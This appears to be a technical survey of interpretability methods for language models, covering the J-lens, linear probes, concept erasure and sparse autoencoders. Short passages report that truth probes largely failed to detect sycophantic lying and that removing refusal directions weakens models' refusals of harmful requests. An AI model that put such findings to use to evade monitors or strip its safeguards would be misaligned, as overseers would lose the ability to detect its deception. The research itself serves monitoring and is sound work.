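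Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, partly because a few values are enormous. Yan and colleagues recognise that both this and the curvature of the function the model computes cause errors. They estimated that both errors were largest in the early layers of Qwen3-8B, which could explain why the J-lens gives poor results there. Their estimate of the total error is less convincing, since it adds a squared prediction error to a squared difference between two matrices, and these quantities have different units.

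They also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Many of the strongest effects are from a position to itself or its near neighbours. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or receive information from many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects improved its recovery of intermediate concepts. Much of what the J-lens shows may therefore concern the next few tokens, even though it averages over all later outputs.

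Ostrow and colleagues ask which directions survive the averaging. They imagine a small push to the activation along a direction v and break the lens's response into three factors:

- **Magnitude** is the average size of the push's effect on the final residual stream, over later tokens and contexts.
- **Lag coherence** measures how far the effect keeps the same direction from one later token to the next. It is 1 if the effect is constant and 0 if the effects cancel.
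- **Context coherence** measures in the same way how consistent the effect is between contexts.

The strength of a direction v is the length of Jv, which is exactly the product of the direction's magnitude, lag coherence and context coherence. For example, if these are 2, 0.5 and 0.8, the strength is 0.8. A direction with a much larger effect could have a strength near zero if its effect reversed at every token. The J-lens should therefore respond strongly to steady properties, such as a document's topic, and weakly to those that change with each word, such as part of speech. The paper's version of the lens differs slightly from the original because it leaves out effects on the current token.

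"Measuring the Effective Bandwidth of Interpretable Channels in Language Models" tested this on four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, fitting J to Wikipedia articles and measuring the three factors on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. The strongest J-lens directions were more coherent than random ones, and all three factors declined steadily from the strongest directions to the weaker ones. Principal components showed no clear order, although in Qwen3-14B their magnitudes matched those of the J-lens directions after the fifth. Each factor stayed high on the new kinds of text, which is the useful finding because the product of the factors is high by construction on the text used for fitting.

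They also trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which three hidden variables persisted for different lengths of time. As the theory predicted, the most persistent variable gave the strongest J-lens direction and the least persistent gave the weakest.

### Why variance does not measure influence

None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional example. A change in the first coordinate always has the same effect on the output at every later token. A change in the second coordinate has an equally large effect, but the effect's sign alternates from token to token, and its starting sign is random in each context. After averaging, only the first coordinate's effect remains:

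J = s × [1 0; 0 0],

where s is the size of the effect and the semicolon separates the matrix's rows.

Suppose the activations have a variance of 0.01 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The only direction the lens reads then contains about 1% of the total variance. If we swap the two variances, the same direction contains about 99%, but J stays the same because the Jacobians don't change.

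So the 10% limit on J-space's share of the variance does not show how much J-space influences the output. Ostrow and colleagues describe their theory as consistent with this low share, but it would be equally consistent with 90%, so it doesn't explain why the share is small in Claude.

The J-lens cannot detect the second coordinate in this example, even though that coordinate affects the output as strongly as the first in any single context. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses for detecting effects that alternate at a chosen rate, and these worked as intended on their artificial sequences. Such a lens would still miss the second coordinate, because the coordinate's random sign cancels between contexts. Their theory describes the singular directions of J but does not cover the sparse, non-negative fit that defines J-space.

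### Responses to activations that never occur

Another problem, shown by the earlier example with h³, is that the slope depends on what the function would do at nearby values that never occur. If h is always 1 or −1, h and h³ give identical outputs, but their average slopes at those points are 1 and 3.

In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the J-lens. They assume that a model's activations lie on a curved surface within the residual stream, called the activation manifold. At each point, some directions run along the surface and others lead off it. A Jacobian includes the model's response to a small push in every direction, so part of it describes how the model responds to activations it does not normally produce.

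They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, one can add almost any matrix to the averaged Jacobian without changing the model's output for any activation on the surface. The added matrix must map to zero any direction that is tangent to the surface at every point. The theorem concerns smooth functions in general, and a real model's architecture and training restrict what it can do off the surface. But in a small demonstration on LLaMA-3.2 3B, they altered a J-lens readout while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged.

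*Measuring the Effective Bandwidth of Interpretable Channels in Language Models* tests how much the ordinary J-lens depends on off-surface directions by splitting each Jacobian into along-surface and off-surface parts and building a lens from each. It evaluates these lenses on Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B, using Gurnee and colleagues' tests for intermediate concepts. The along-surface lens performed substantially worse than the full one, and much of the useful information came from the off-surface part. In middle and late layers, the along-surface parts of different Jacobians increasingly cancelled when averaged.

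Mackey and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they split the activations and left the J-lens whole. In Qwen, the median rank that the lens gave the target words averaged 462 for the full activation, 137 for its along-surface part, and 9,609 for its off-surface part (lower is better). The two results are compatible, because a direction that leads off the surface at one activation may run along it at another. Responses to off-surface pushes in some contexts could therefore help the lens read activations in others.

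The exact split is uncertain because nobody knows the shape of the surface. Mackey and colleagues estimated the shape in two ways, and in OLMo the two estimates overlapped only slightly more than random subspaces would. Using more text improved the along-surface lens on Qwen, so part of its disadvantage may come from too little data.

### Concepts without a single token

The tokenizer limits all the J-lens capacity figures, because only single tokens have J-lens vectors. "Blackmail" appears in the readout as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A concept with no token of its own might be spread over several vectors, which would raise occupancy, or match none of them, which would lower it. An occupancy of 25 is therefore not an upper limit on how many concepts the model can use at once.

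This limitation also makes failed swaps hard to interpret. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and similar facts, the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 trials. When they swapped number words, it did so in none of 48. The model may calculate with small numbers outside J-space, or represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for number words.

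A list of tokens also leaves out how concepts relate to one another. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model has linked the number to the animal.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. One, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words, including some with several tokens. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the activations at the ends of these passages and adjusted the result for the overall mean and spread of the activations. This lens recovered intermediate concepts about equally well whether their names had one token or four, while the J-lens's performance fell sharply as names grew longer. But the template lens sometimes showed the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

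The oracle lens can produce whole phrases. One trained model proposes phrases for an activation, and another converts them into vectors like those of the template lens. When the model being studied read an email in a blackmail test scenario, the oracle lens produced "personal leverage over him", much more informative than "black". In Claude Haiku 4.5, its phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance.

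That figure is not directly comparable with the J-lens's 10%. It was measured on a different model, without subtracting a random control, and with activations rescaled so that low-variance directions count as much as high-variance ones. Obtaining it also required training two additional models, while the J-lens needs only an average of Jacobians.

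## How many directions does a probe need to recover a property?

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property reads one direction, and a linear probe for C classes reads at most C − 1. The property can affect many more. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes could still tell true statements from false ones after researchers had removed 14 directions that carried the same information. A different method can hide a yes-or-no property from linear probes by removing one direction. Both results can hold for the same activations because the first method counts directions from which a probe can read the property, while the second counts how many directions must be removed to hide it from every linear probe.

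### What one probe reads, and what many can

A linear probe for two classes computes w · h + b, where h is the activation, w is the learned weight vector and b sets the threshold. The probe therefore uses only the activation's component along one direction, that of w.

A probe for more than two classes has one weight vector per class and picks the class with the highest score. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which one is highest, so only the differences between the weight vectors matter. With three classes, the differences w₁ − w₃ and w₂ − w₃ span two dimensions. The part-of-speech probe in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) spans 15 directions, the maximum for 16 classes.

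The narrowness of one probe is a poor guide to how much people could read with many. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. They then trained a separate probe for each of the six positions, all on the same hidden state of 256 numbers. Each probe could use up to 19 directions, so together they could use up to 114. In the simplest type of network, all six probes were almost perfectly accurate.

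Counting the separate readings a set of probes gives is harder than counting the probes' directions. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted six probes in each of five models. The weight vectors were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine below 0.06, and the preprint concludes that the six properties are structurally independent.

However, probes with nearly perpendicular weights can give similar readings. Suppose activations have variance 1 along one direction and 0.01 along two others. Probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of only 0.1, but their readings have a correlation of 0.92 because both depend mostly on the first direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the cosine by the covariance of the activations. Across pairs of datasets, this version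 explained 98% of the variation in how well a truth probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

### Circles and other shapes

A probe needs more than one direction to recover some properties. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in order around a circle. Tuesday and Sunday project to the same point on the line through Monday and the circle's centre, so a probe that reads only this line cannot tell them apart. Two directions are enough to separate all seven days, fewer than the six allowed by the limit of C − 1. If each day's weight vector points to that day's place on the circle, the correct day always gets the highest score.

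Not every two-dimensional pattern counts as a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after rotation and shifting, it splits into two parts that are statistically independent or that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds that each have their own direction could be parts that are never active together. A circle fits neither case, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values.

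Real features meet these conditions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of sparse-dictionary directions from GPT-2 by how irreducible they were. The groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They found few other interpretable groups, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

They also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They projected the activation at "Monday" onto its five strongest principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. They moved the model's point on the circle to another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Swapping all five components usually had less effect, but that test left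 the rest of the activation unchanged, so information about the original day may have remained there. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, about as many as expected from guessing.

Arithmetic gives higher counts. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad et al., 2026) studied 108 quantities involved in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as digits and carries, in three models with a width of 4,096. For each quantity, it averaged the activations for each value and kept the directions along which these averages differed more than they would by chance. The median number of directions was nine, the mean was 18.3 and the maximum was 199. The median may largely reflect the labels, since a digit has ten possible values and ten averages can differ along at most nine directions.

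Kumar and colleagues then fitted shapes inside these subspaces, most commonly a helix whose radius changes with the value. Each shape occupied at most five dimensions. Replacing the activation's component in those dimensions with its average lowered the models' accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, which is 61% of the 12.6-point drop for the full subspace. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 42%.

The directions for one quantity often also carry others. For example, the last digit of 23 × 17 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for that digit could work by reading the product 21. When Kumar and colleagues removed related quantities from the activations, the evidence for the shape did not become stronger in 81% of cases. They interpret this as a sign that the shape comes from a related quantity. This result depends on which related quantities they listed.

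Steering experiments also suggest caution about claims that a concept needs a subspace. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) looked for regions of activation space that represent categories such as animals, countries and days. They sampled points from each region, blended them into a model's activations, and checked whether the resulting text covered the category. Subspaces did better than single directions through the origin, but much of the improvement came from centring the samples on the concept's average activation. Scores changed little between 1 and 16 dimensions, so a single line through that average did nearly as well as a 16-dimensional subspace.

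### Truth and refusal

A probe trained on a narrow set of statements may learn a direction that works only for them. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A second is 3 for true affirmative sentences and −3 for false ones, with the signs reversed for negated sentences. A probe trained on affirmative sentences might add the two coordinates, which gives 4 for a true affirmative sentence but −2 for a true negated one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier proposal that solves this problem with a two-dimensional subspace, from which a linear probe can read truth in both kinds of sentence.

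Ying and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested probes on different kinds of truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's statements. But they mostly failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, with a detection score of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them, so a suitable direction existed, but the probes trained on narrower data did not recover it.

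Other researchers count the directions that control a behaviour by looking for a concept cone, which is the set of all non-negative combinations of several perpendicular directions. Each combination should affect the behaviour in the same way. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues introduced this method in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) and found multi-dimensional cones for refusal, the trained tendency to decline harmful requests.

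Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, applied this method to simple true-or-false statements. Removing a single random direction within a five-dimensional cone from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B made correct answers wrong in 97–100% of cases. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, this rate fell from 100% for a two-dimensional cone to 27% for a five-dimensional one. They tested no cones with more than five dimensions, so the larger models' cones may have more.

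The number of directions needed to recover refusal depends on the intervention. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and replies to incomplete questions. Pairs of directions were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart. Adding any one of them to the activations had much the same effect on how often models refused, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how they made models refuse.

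After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models still declined about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities, so that direction is not necessary for every kind of refusal. Adding directions shows only that each one is enough to trigger refusal.

The number of directions may also depend on how developers train the model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), a case study of a small OLMo-2 model, traced the concentration of refusal in a few directions to training examples that begin with the same few phrases. More varied openings could raise the stable rank of the resulting change in activations, which made refusal harder to remove.

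### Counting directions by removing them

Concept erasure offers a more direct way to measure how widely a property is spread. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance on held-out data.

The number of removals measures width. Ying and colleagues used a version of this method to separate general truth directions from specialised ones. They removed five directions shared by all their datasets, then three shared by four kinds of truth, and then six shared by definitions, facts and fiction. After these 14 removals, they still found, for each of these three kinds, four more directions that predicted truth with high accuracy.

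An experiment on language identity shows why the third step is essential. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) collected activations for the same maths problems in 11 languages and estimated the directions along which the activations change most in translation. They removed between 1 and 100 of these directions from four models and tried to identify the language. When they removed ten directions based on language averages, the original probe's accuracy fell to 24–36% in three of the models and to 95% in the fourth. Retrained probes stayed above 99.7% in every test, compared with about 9% for chance. Without retraining, one could wrongly conclude that ten directions held most of the information about language.

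These results do not mean that a probe needs more than 100 directions to recover the language. Punglia and colleagues chose the directions along which activations differed most between translations, but the language could still be easy to read from directions along which they differed little. The hundred directions accounted for 74% of the squared differences between translations in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B. They also estimated the directions on competition problems and tested the probes on simpler school problems. Removing all ten average-based directions should make the languages' average activations equal on the competition problems, but small differences could remain on the school problems.

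### Why one removal can be enough

Least-squares Concept Erasure (LEACE) calculates in one step which directions to remove, instead of training one probe after another. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), it needs to remove at most one direction for a yes-or-no property and at most C − 1 for a property with C classes. When Ying and colleagues applied LEACE to one kind of truth at a time, retrained probes did no better than chance on that kind.

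A two-dimensional example shows why INLP needs more steps. Suppose a property shifts the average activation by 1 in both coordinates. All other variation is Gaussian, with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. The best probe relies more on the less noisy coordinate, with weights (1, 4), and is right 87% of the time.

INLP removes the activation's component along (1, 4). The class averages still differ along the perpendicular direction (4, −1), so a retrained probe is right 65% of the time. LEACE also takes its reading along (1, 4), but it subtracts a multiple of (1, 1), the direction in which the averages differ. For example, an activation at (2, 1) relative to the overall mean has a reading of 2 + 4 = 6. LEACE divides this by 5, the reading of (1, 1), and subtracts 1.2 × (1, 1), which leaves (0.8, −0.2). Applying this to every activation makes the class averages equal,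 and a retrained linear probe is right only 50% of the time.

In general,

LEACE(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ),

where μ is the mean activation and Σ is the covariance matrix. Reading from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean, rescales the activations so that their variance is equal in every direction, and uses P to select the directions correlated with the labels. It then undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from h. Of all the linear edits that remove the correlation, this one changes the activations least.

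The two counts therefore measure different things. INLP's count reflects how redundantly the activations encode a property, but it also depends on the other variation in the activations. If the noise in the example were equal in both coordinates, one removal would be enough. The LEACE limit depends only on the number of classes, so it does not show whether the property appears in one direction or in hundreds. A third method, RLACE, lies between the two. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a contest between a linear predictor and an eraser that can remove only a limited number of directions.

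Even perfect linear erasure can leave information behind. LEACE makes the class averages equal, but the classes may still differ in how their activations vary around the average. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a quadratic reader could recover a concept from the covariance of a vision model's activations after LEACE.

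### Too many dimensions, too few labels

In a high-dimensional space, a linear probe can fit labels that mean nothing. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 how often this happens. Suppose N points in d dimensions have no special alignment, and someone splits them at random into two classes. The probability that a linear probe with a fixed threshold of zero can separate the classes perfectly is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)] / 2^N,

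where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For four points in two dimensions, this is 2 × (1 + 3) / 16, or one half. The probability is always 100% when N is at most d, and exactly 50% when N is 2d. An adjustable threshold counts as one extra dimension.

For a width of 4,096, the halfway point is 8,192 activations. The change around it is abrupt:

| Labelled activations | Chance that a probe can fit random labels perfectly |
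|---|---|
| 4,096 or fewer | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,192 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero |

Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore worthless as evidence in many probing studies. In each round of their experiment, Punglia and colleagues trained on 2,200 activations, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of one of their models, Qwen3-8B. Their result is convincing because they measured accuracy on problems outside the training data.

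INLP has the same weakness. Ying and colleagues had about 1,200 statements for most kinds of truth, and their main model has a width of 8,192. If the activations had no special alignment, a probe could still fit the training labels perfectly after INLP had removed 6,900 directions, because more than 1,200 dimensions would remain. The decision to stop removing directions therefore has to be based on held-out accuracy.

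A linear probe for two classes reads only one direction, no matter how many weights it has. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared such a probe, with 1,024 weights, to a reading along one direction found by a simple method. On 400 examples, the two matched to four decimal places when separating reasoning tasks from factual recall. The preprint treats this as evidence against an encoding in several directions, but it shows only that the simple method found an equally good direction. Testing whether there were others would require removing that direction and retraining the probe.

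Reducing the number of dimensions can make a probe more accurate when labels are scarce. *Beyond Language* (2026) reports that probes on a ten-dimensional subspace were 8 to 20 percentage points more accurate than probes on the full activation. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. Some of this gain may come from the choice of subspace, which was based on the average activation for each concept and so already contained information about the labels.

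### Regularisation and control tasks

Researchers usually limit overfitting by penalising large weights. Li and Subramani use ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights to the fitting error. The effective degrees of freedom measure how much flexibility remains:

df = Σ sᵢ / (sᵢ + λ),

where sᵢ is the sum of the squared activations along the i-th principal direction. Suppose sᵢ is 1,000 in 100 directions and 1 in the other 3,996, and λ is 100. The first group contributes 91 degrees of freedom and the second 40, so a probe with 4,096 weights is about as flexible as an unpenalised one with 131. It still reads one direction for each yes-or-no property. The penalty also makes it harder for the probe to use information that lies along directions with little variance.

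A probe can do well on held-out data by memorising words, because the same words often appear in the training and test sets. A control task tests for this. Li and Subramani gave each distinct word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Each word keeps its label wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed on new sentences just by recognising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

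Linear probes for English grammatical endings, such as plural and past tense, were about 90–100% accurate in every layer, with a selectivity of 0.4–0.6. Probes for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", were 80–100% accurate in early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani conclude that the probes mostly used surface correlations. But the control task is a poor test here because, like the base-form task, it requires the probe to recognise individual words. Selectivity would therefore be low even if the activations represented base forms clearly.

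### Linear or non-linear probes?

One reason to use linear probes is that they have less capacity to memorise. Li and Subramani compared them with small neural networks with 64 hidden units. The networks were slightly more accurate at identifying base forms but less selective for both kinds of property, so some of their advantage probably came from memorising. Saurez and colleagues' argument from the model's architecture also favours linear probes.

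Linear probes can miss information that a model uses, because the model's MLP layers are non-linear. This happened in Saurez and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that the property is not linearly readable.

Usable information, or V-information, makes this dependence on the reader explicit. It measures how much the best probe of a permitted kind reduces average log loss compared with a probe that ignores the activation. Suppose a coordinate is 1 or −1 for one class and 2 or −2 for the other, with all four values equally common. Both classes average zero, so the best linear probe fitted by logistic regression assigns each class a 50% probability for every activation, and the usable information is zero bits. A probe that can square the coordinate gets 1 or 4 and always identifies the class, so it recovers one bit. If a later layer computed the square,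 a linear probe there would also recover one bit, even though the layer had added no information.

Non-linear probes also make it harder to count directions. *MANCE* (2026) describes Obliviator, an eraser designed to remove non-linear information. Obliviator transforms the activations into new non-linear features, then removes the most predictive directions among those features, so the number of directions it removes is not a count of directions in the residual stream.

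## How much of an activation do sparse dictionaries capture?

Sparse dictionaries often explain between two thirds and 85% of the variance in a model's activations, using a few dozen to a few hundred directions at a time. The remainder also affects the model's performance. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, which raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. A dictionary can also explain most of the variance without finding the features that produced it.

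### How a TopK autoencoder works

In the TopK version of the sparse autoencoder, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, the encoder and decoder are

z = TopK(E(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + b,

where h is the activation, b is a learned offset and ĥ is the reconstruction. The encoder matrix E has one row for each of n features, and the dot product of that row with h − b gives the feature's provisional strength. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix D has one column for each feature, which is its direction in the dictionary. If four features have strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 and k is 2, the reconstruction is 0.9 times the first direction plus 0.7 times the second, plus b. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimise the squared distance between h and ĥ.

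Earlier autoencoders penalized the sum of the strengths instead of fixing k. The penalty pushes every strength towards zero, so the reconstructions are too small. A later design, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold and lets the number of active features vary. BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a batch of activations, so some activations get more features than others.

The width of a dictionary can mean the number of features it contains, the number of dimensions their directions span, or the number of features active at a time, and these can differ by orders of magnitude. The Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B contain 32,768 features, whose directions can span at most 4,096 dimensions (the width of the model), and 50 features are active at a time. Each reconstruction therefore combines only 50 directions, but another activation can use a different 50. Which features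 are active depends on all 32,768 dot products, one per feature, so changing the activation in almost any direction can change which features are active.

Researchers partly decide how many features are active. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) trained a linear probe to predict a text's complexity and used its score to set k, the number of active features. On example texts, their dictionary for Pythia-160M used 103 features for the simplest and 394 for the most complex. Their formula converts the score into a number between a minimum and a maximum that they chose, so these figures don't measure how many features the texts contain. The higher figure is more than half of the model's width of 768, so the description is no longer very sparse.

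Reconstruction becomes trivial if either k or the dictionary is large enough. If k is as large as the width, almost any dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly. If k is 1 but the dictionary is enormous, it can contain a direction close to every activation. Gao and colleagues point out that such a dictionary would give perfect reconstructions and explain nothing. A reconstruction score therefore means little unless the paper also gives n and k.

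### When sparse features are recoverable

An activation with d coordinates gives d equations for n unknown feature strengths. When n is larger than d, many combinations of features produce the same activation. Compressed sensing, a theory from signal processing, shows that the right combination can still be unique if few features are active.

Suppose two different combinations of k features gave the same activation. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that equals zero. This is impossible if every group of 2k directions is linearly independent, so there can be only one combination. In practice, different combinations also have to be far enough apart to survive noise. The number of possible combinations grows with n, and keeping them all apart takes roughly

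k ln(n/k)

dimensions, multiplied by a constant that depends on the method and the noise. This is the same expression that Garg and colleagues found for non-linear decoding.

The formula gives 324 dimensions for 50 active features out of 32,768, and 495 for 50 out of a million. Both are far below Llama's width of 4,096, so a lack of dimensions alone would not prevent recovery.

The theory assumes that the activation is a sparse combination of directions, with little left over, and that these directions overlap only slightly. Two activations of strength 1 along perpendicular directions are 1.41 apart. If the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, the activations are only 0.32 apart, and modest noise can make one look like the other. Related concepts may well have directions this close.

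Standard compressed sensing starts with known directions and searches for the best combination of them. A sparse autoencoder has to learn the directions, and its encoder picks the active features in a single step. Learning the directions can fail even when the activations are sparse by construction.

### Explaining the variance without finding the features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by combining about 20 of them with varying strengths. The formula gives 101 dimensions here, so the test is close to the limit. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

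When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in BatchTopK's dictionary.

In a more realistic version, some features were about 20,000 times as common as others. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This follows from the training objective, because a feature that is almost never active adds almost nothing to the average squared error.

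A dictionary can explain a respectable share of the variance without recovering the right directions. By a rough calculation, for any activation in 100 dimensions, a good search through 3,200 random directions could find 20 that together explain well over half of it.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained restricted autoencoders on real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B. One kind froze its decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze its encoder in the same way. A third could adjust its decoder directions, but only while each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table compares the scores they report for the restricted and ordinary versions.

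| Test | Restricted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well a model's description of a feature predicts its activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results are strong evidence that the usual tests cannot confirm that a dictionary has found the model's own features. They are weaker evidence that ordinary dictionaries learn nothing more than random ones, because the restricted versions still learn a lot. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that point. Even with a fixed decoder, the encoder can learn when to use each direction.

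### What the reconstruction leaves out

The usual measure of what is missing is the average squared error divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for this on GPT-4:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second depends only on the number of active features, so a larger dictionary cannot reduce it. The formula gives these approximate errors:

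| Features in dictionary | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 47% | 39% |
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

The last row is an extrapolation, but including a constant term substantially improved the fit. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain something, such as noise, with a different structure from sparse features.

Squared error doesn't measure how much the missing part matters to the model, so researchers also put the reconstruction into the model and measure the loss. The result depends heavily on the baseline. The GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the residual stream, but zeroing is so damaging that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to compare the loss with that of models trained with less compute, and found that it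 matched a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The effect of reconstruction error also depends on which activations are reconstructed. Wang and colleagues used 50 active features to reconstruct the attention outputs of one middle layer in Llama-3.1-8B. The normalised error was 0.33, but the model's loss rose by only about 0.008, because these outputs are just one update to the residual stream and the rest of the stream was intact.

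### The error that persists

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector, h − ĥ. Using published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they fitted a linear map to predict the error from the original activation. On new activations, the map explained 15–72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. A linear probe also predicted the size of the squared error, usually explaining 70–95% of its variation.

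A linear map can predict part of the error if the dictionary lacks some features. Suppose a model has a direction for chess but the dictionary doesn't. Whenever a text mentions chess, the error contains that direction, and a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can estimate how strongly. As expected, this part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew and learned more features.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the part that the linear map could not predict made up roughly the same share of the activation's variance across dictionaries of very different sizes, as long as the number of active features was the same. In other layers, its share fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. The larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as the smaller ones.

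One possible cause is that the encoder chooses the wrong features from a good dictionary. Engels and colleagues tested this by replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that Anthropic later used for J-space. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the non-linear part. They also trained new autoencoders on the linear and non-linear parts of one dictionary's error. The autoencoder for the non-linear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret.

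Each part of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the non-linear part isn't harmless noise. Engels and colleagues conclude that it probably contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear part, so making dictionaries larger may not be the best way to explain the rest. Their evidence for a constant remainder comes mainly from two layers, and they did not identify what it consists of. Later results from Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary can explain variance with the wrong directions, so a shrinking linear error doesn't prove that the dictionary is learning the missing features.

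### Features that never activate

A dictionary can use far fewer features than it contains. Researchers call a feature dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a training term that makes dead features reconstruct the remaining error.

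Wang and colleagues measured how much more common dead features are for attention outputs, with their lower effective rank, than for the residual stream. These are their figures for dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Layer | Attention output, 32 active | Attention output, 64 active | Residual stream, 32 active | Residual stream, 64 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 84.8% dead | 67.0% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
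| 15 | 68.7% | 41.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| 23 | 58.5% | 41.6% | 0.13% | 0.15% |

The layer-7 attention dictionary was designed to have four times as many features as the space has dimensions, but 84.8% of its features are dead. That leaves about 2,490 live features, fewer than the space's 4,096 dimensions.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dead features were partly caused by random starting directions. If a feature's direction lies mostly where the activations barely vary, the feature responds weakly and rarely makes the top k. They therefore projected the starting directions onto the 768 strongest principal components of the attention outputs. In a dictionary of 32,768 features with 50 active, this cut the average number of dead features from 16,144 to 4. Starting in a random subspace instead made training worse, so the benefit depended on the choice of subspace.

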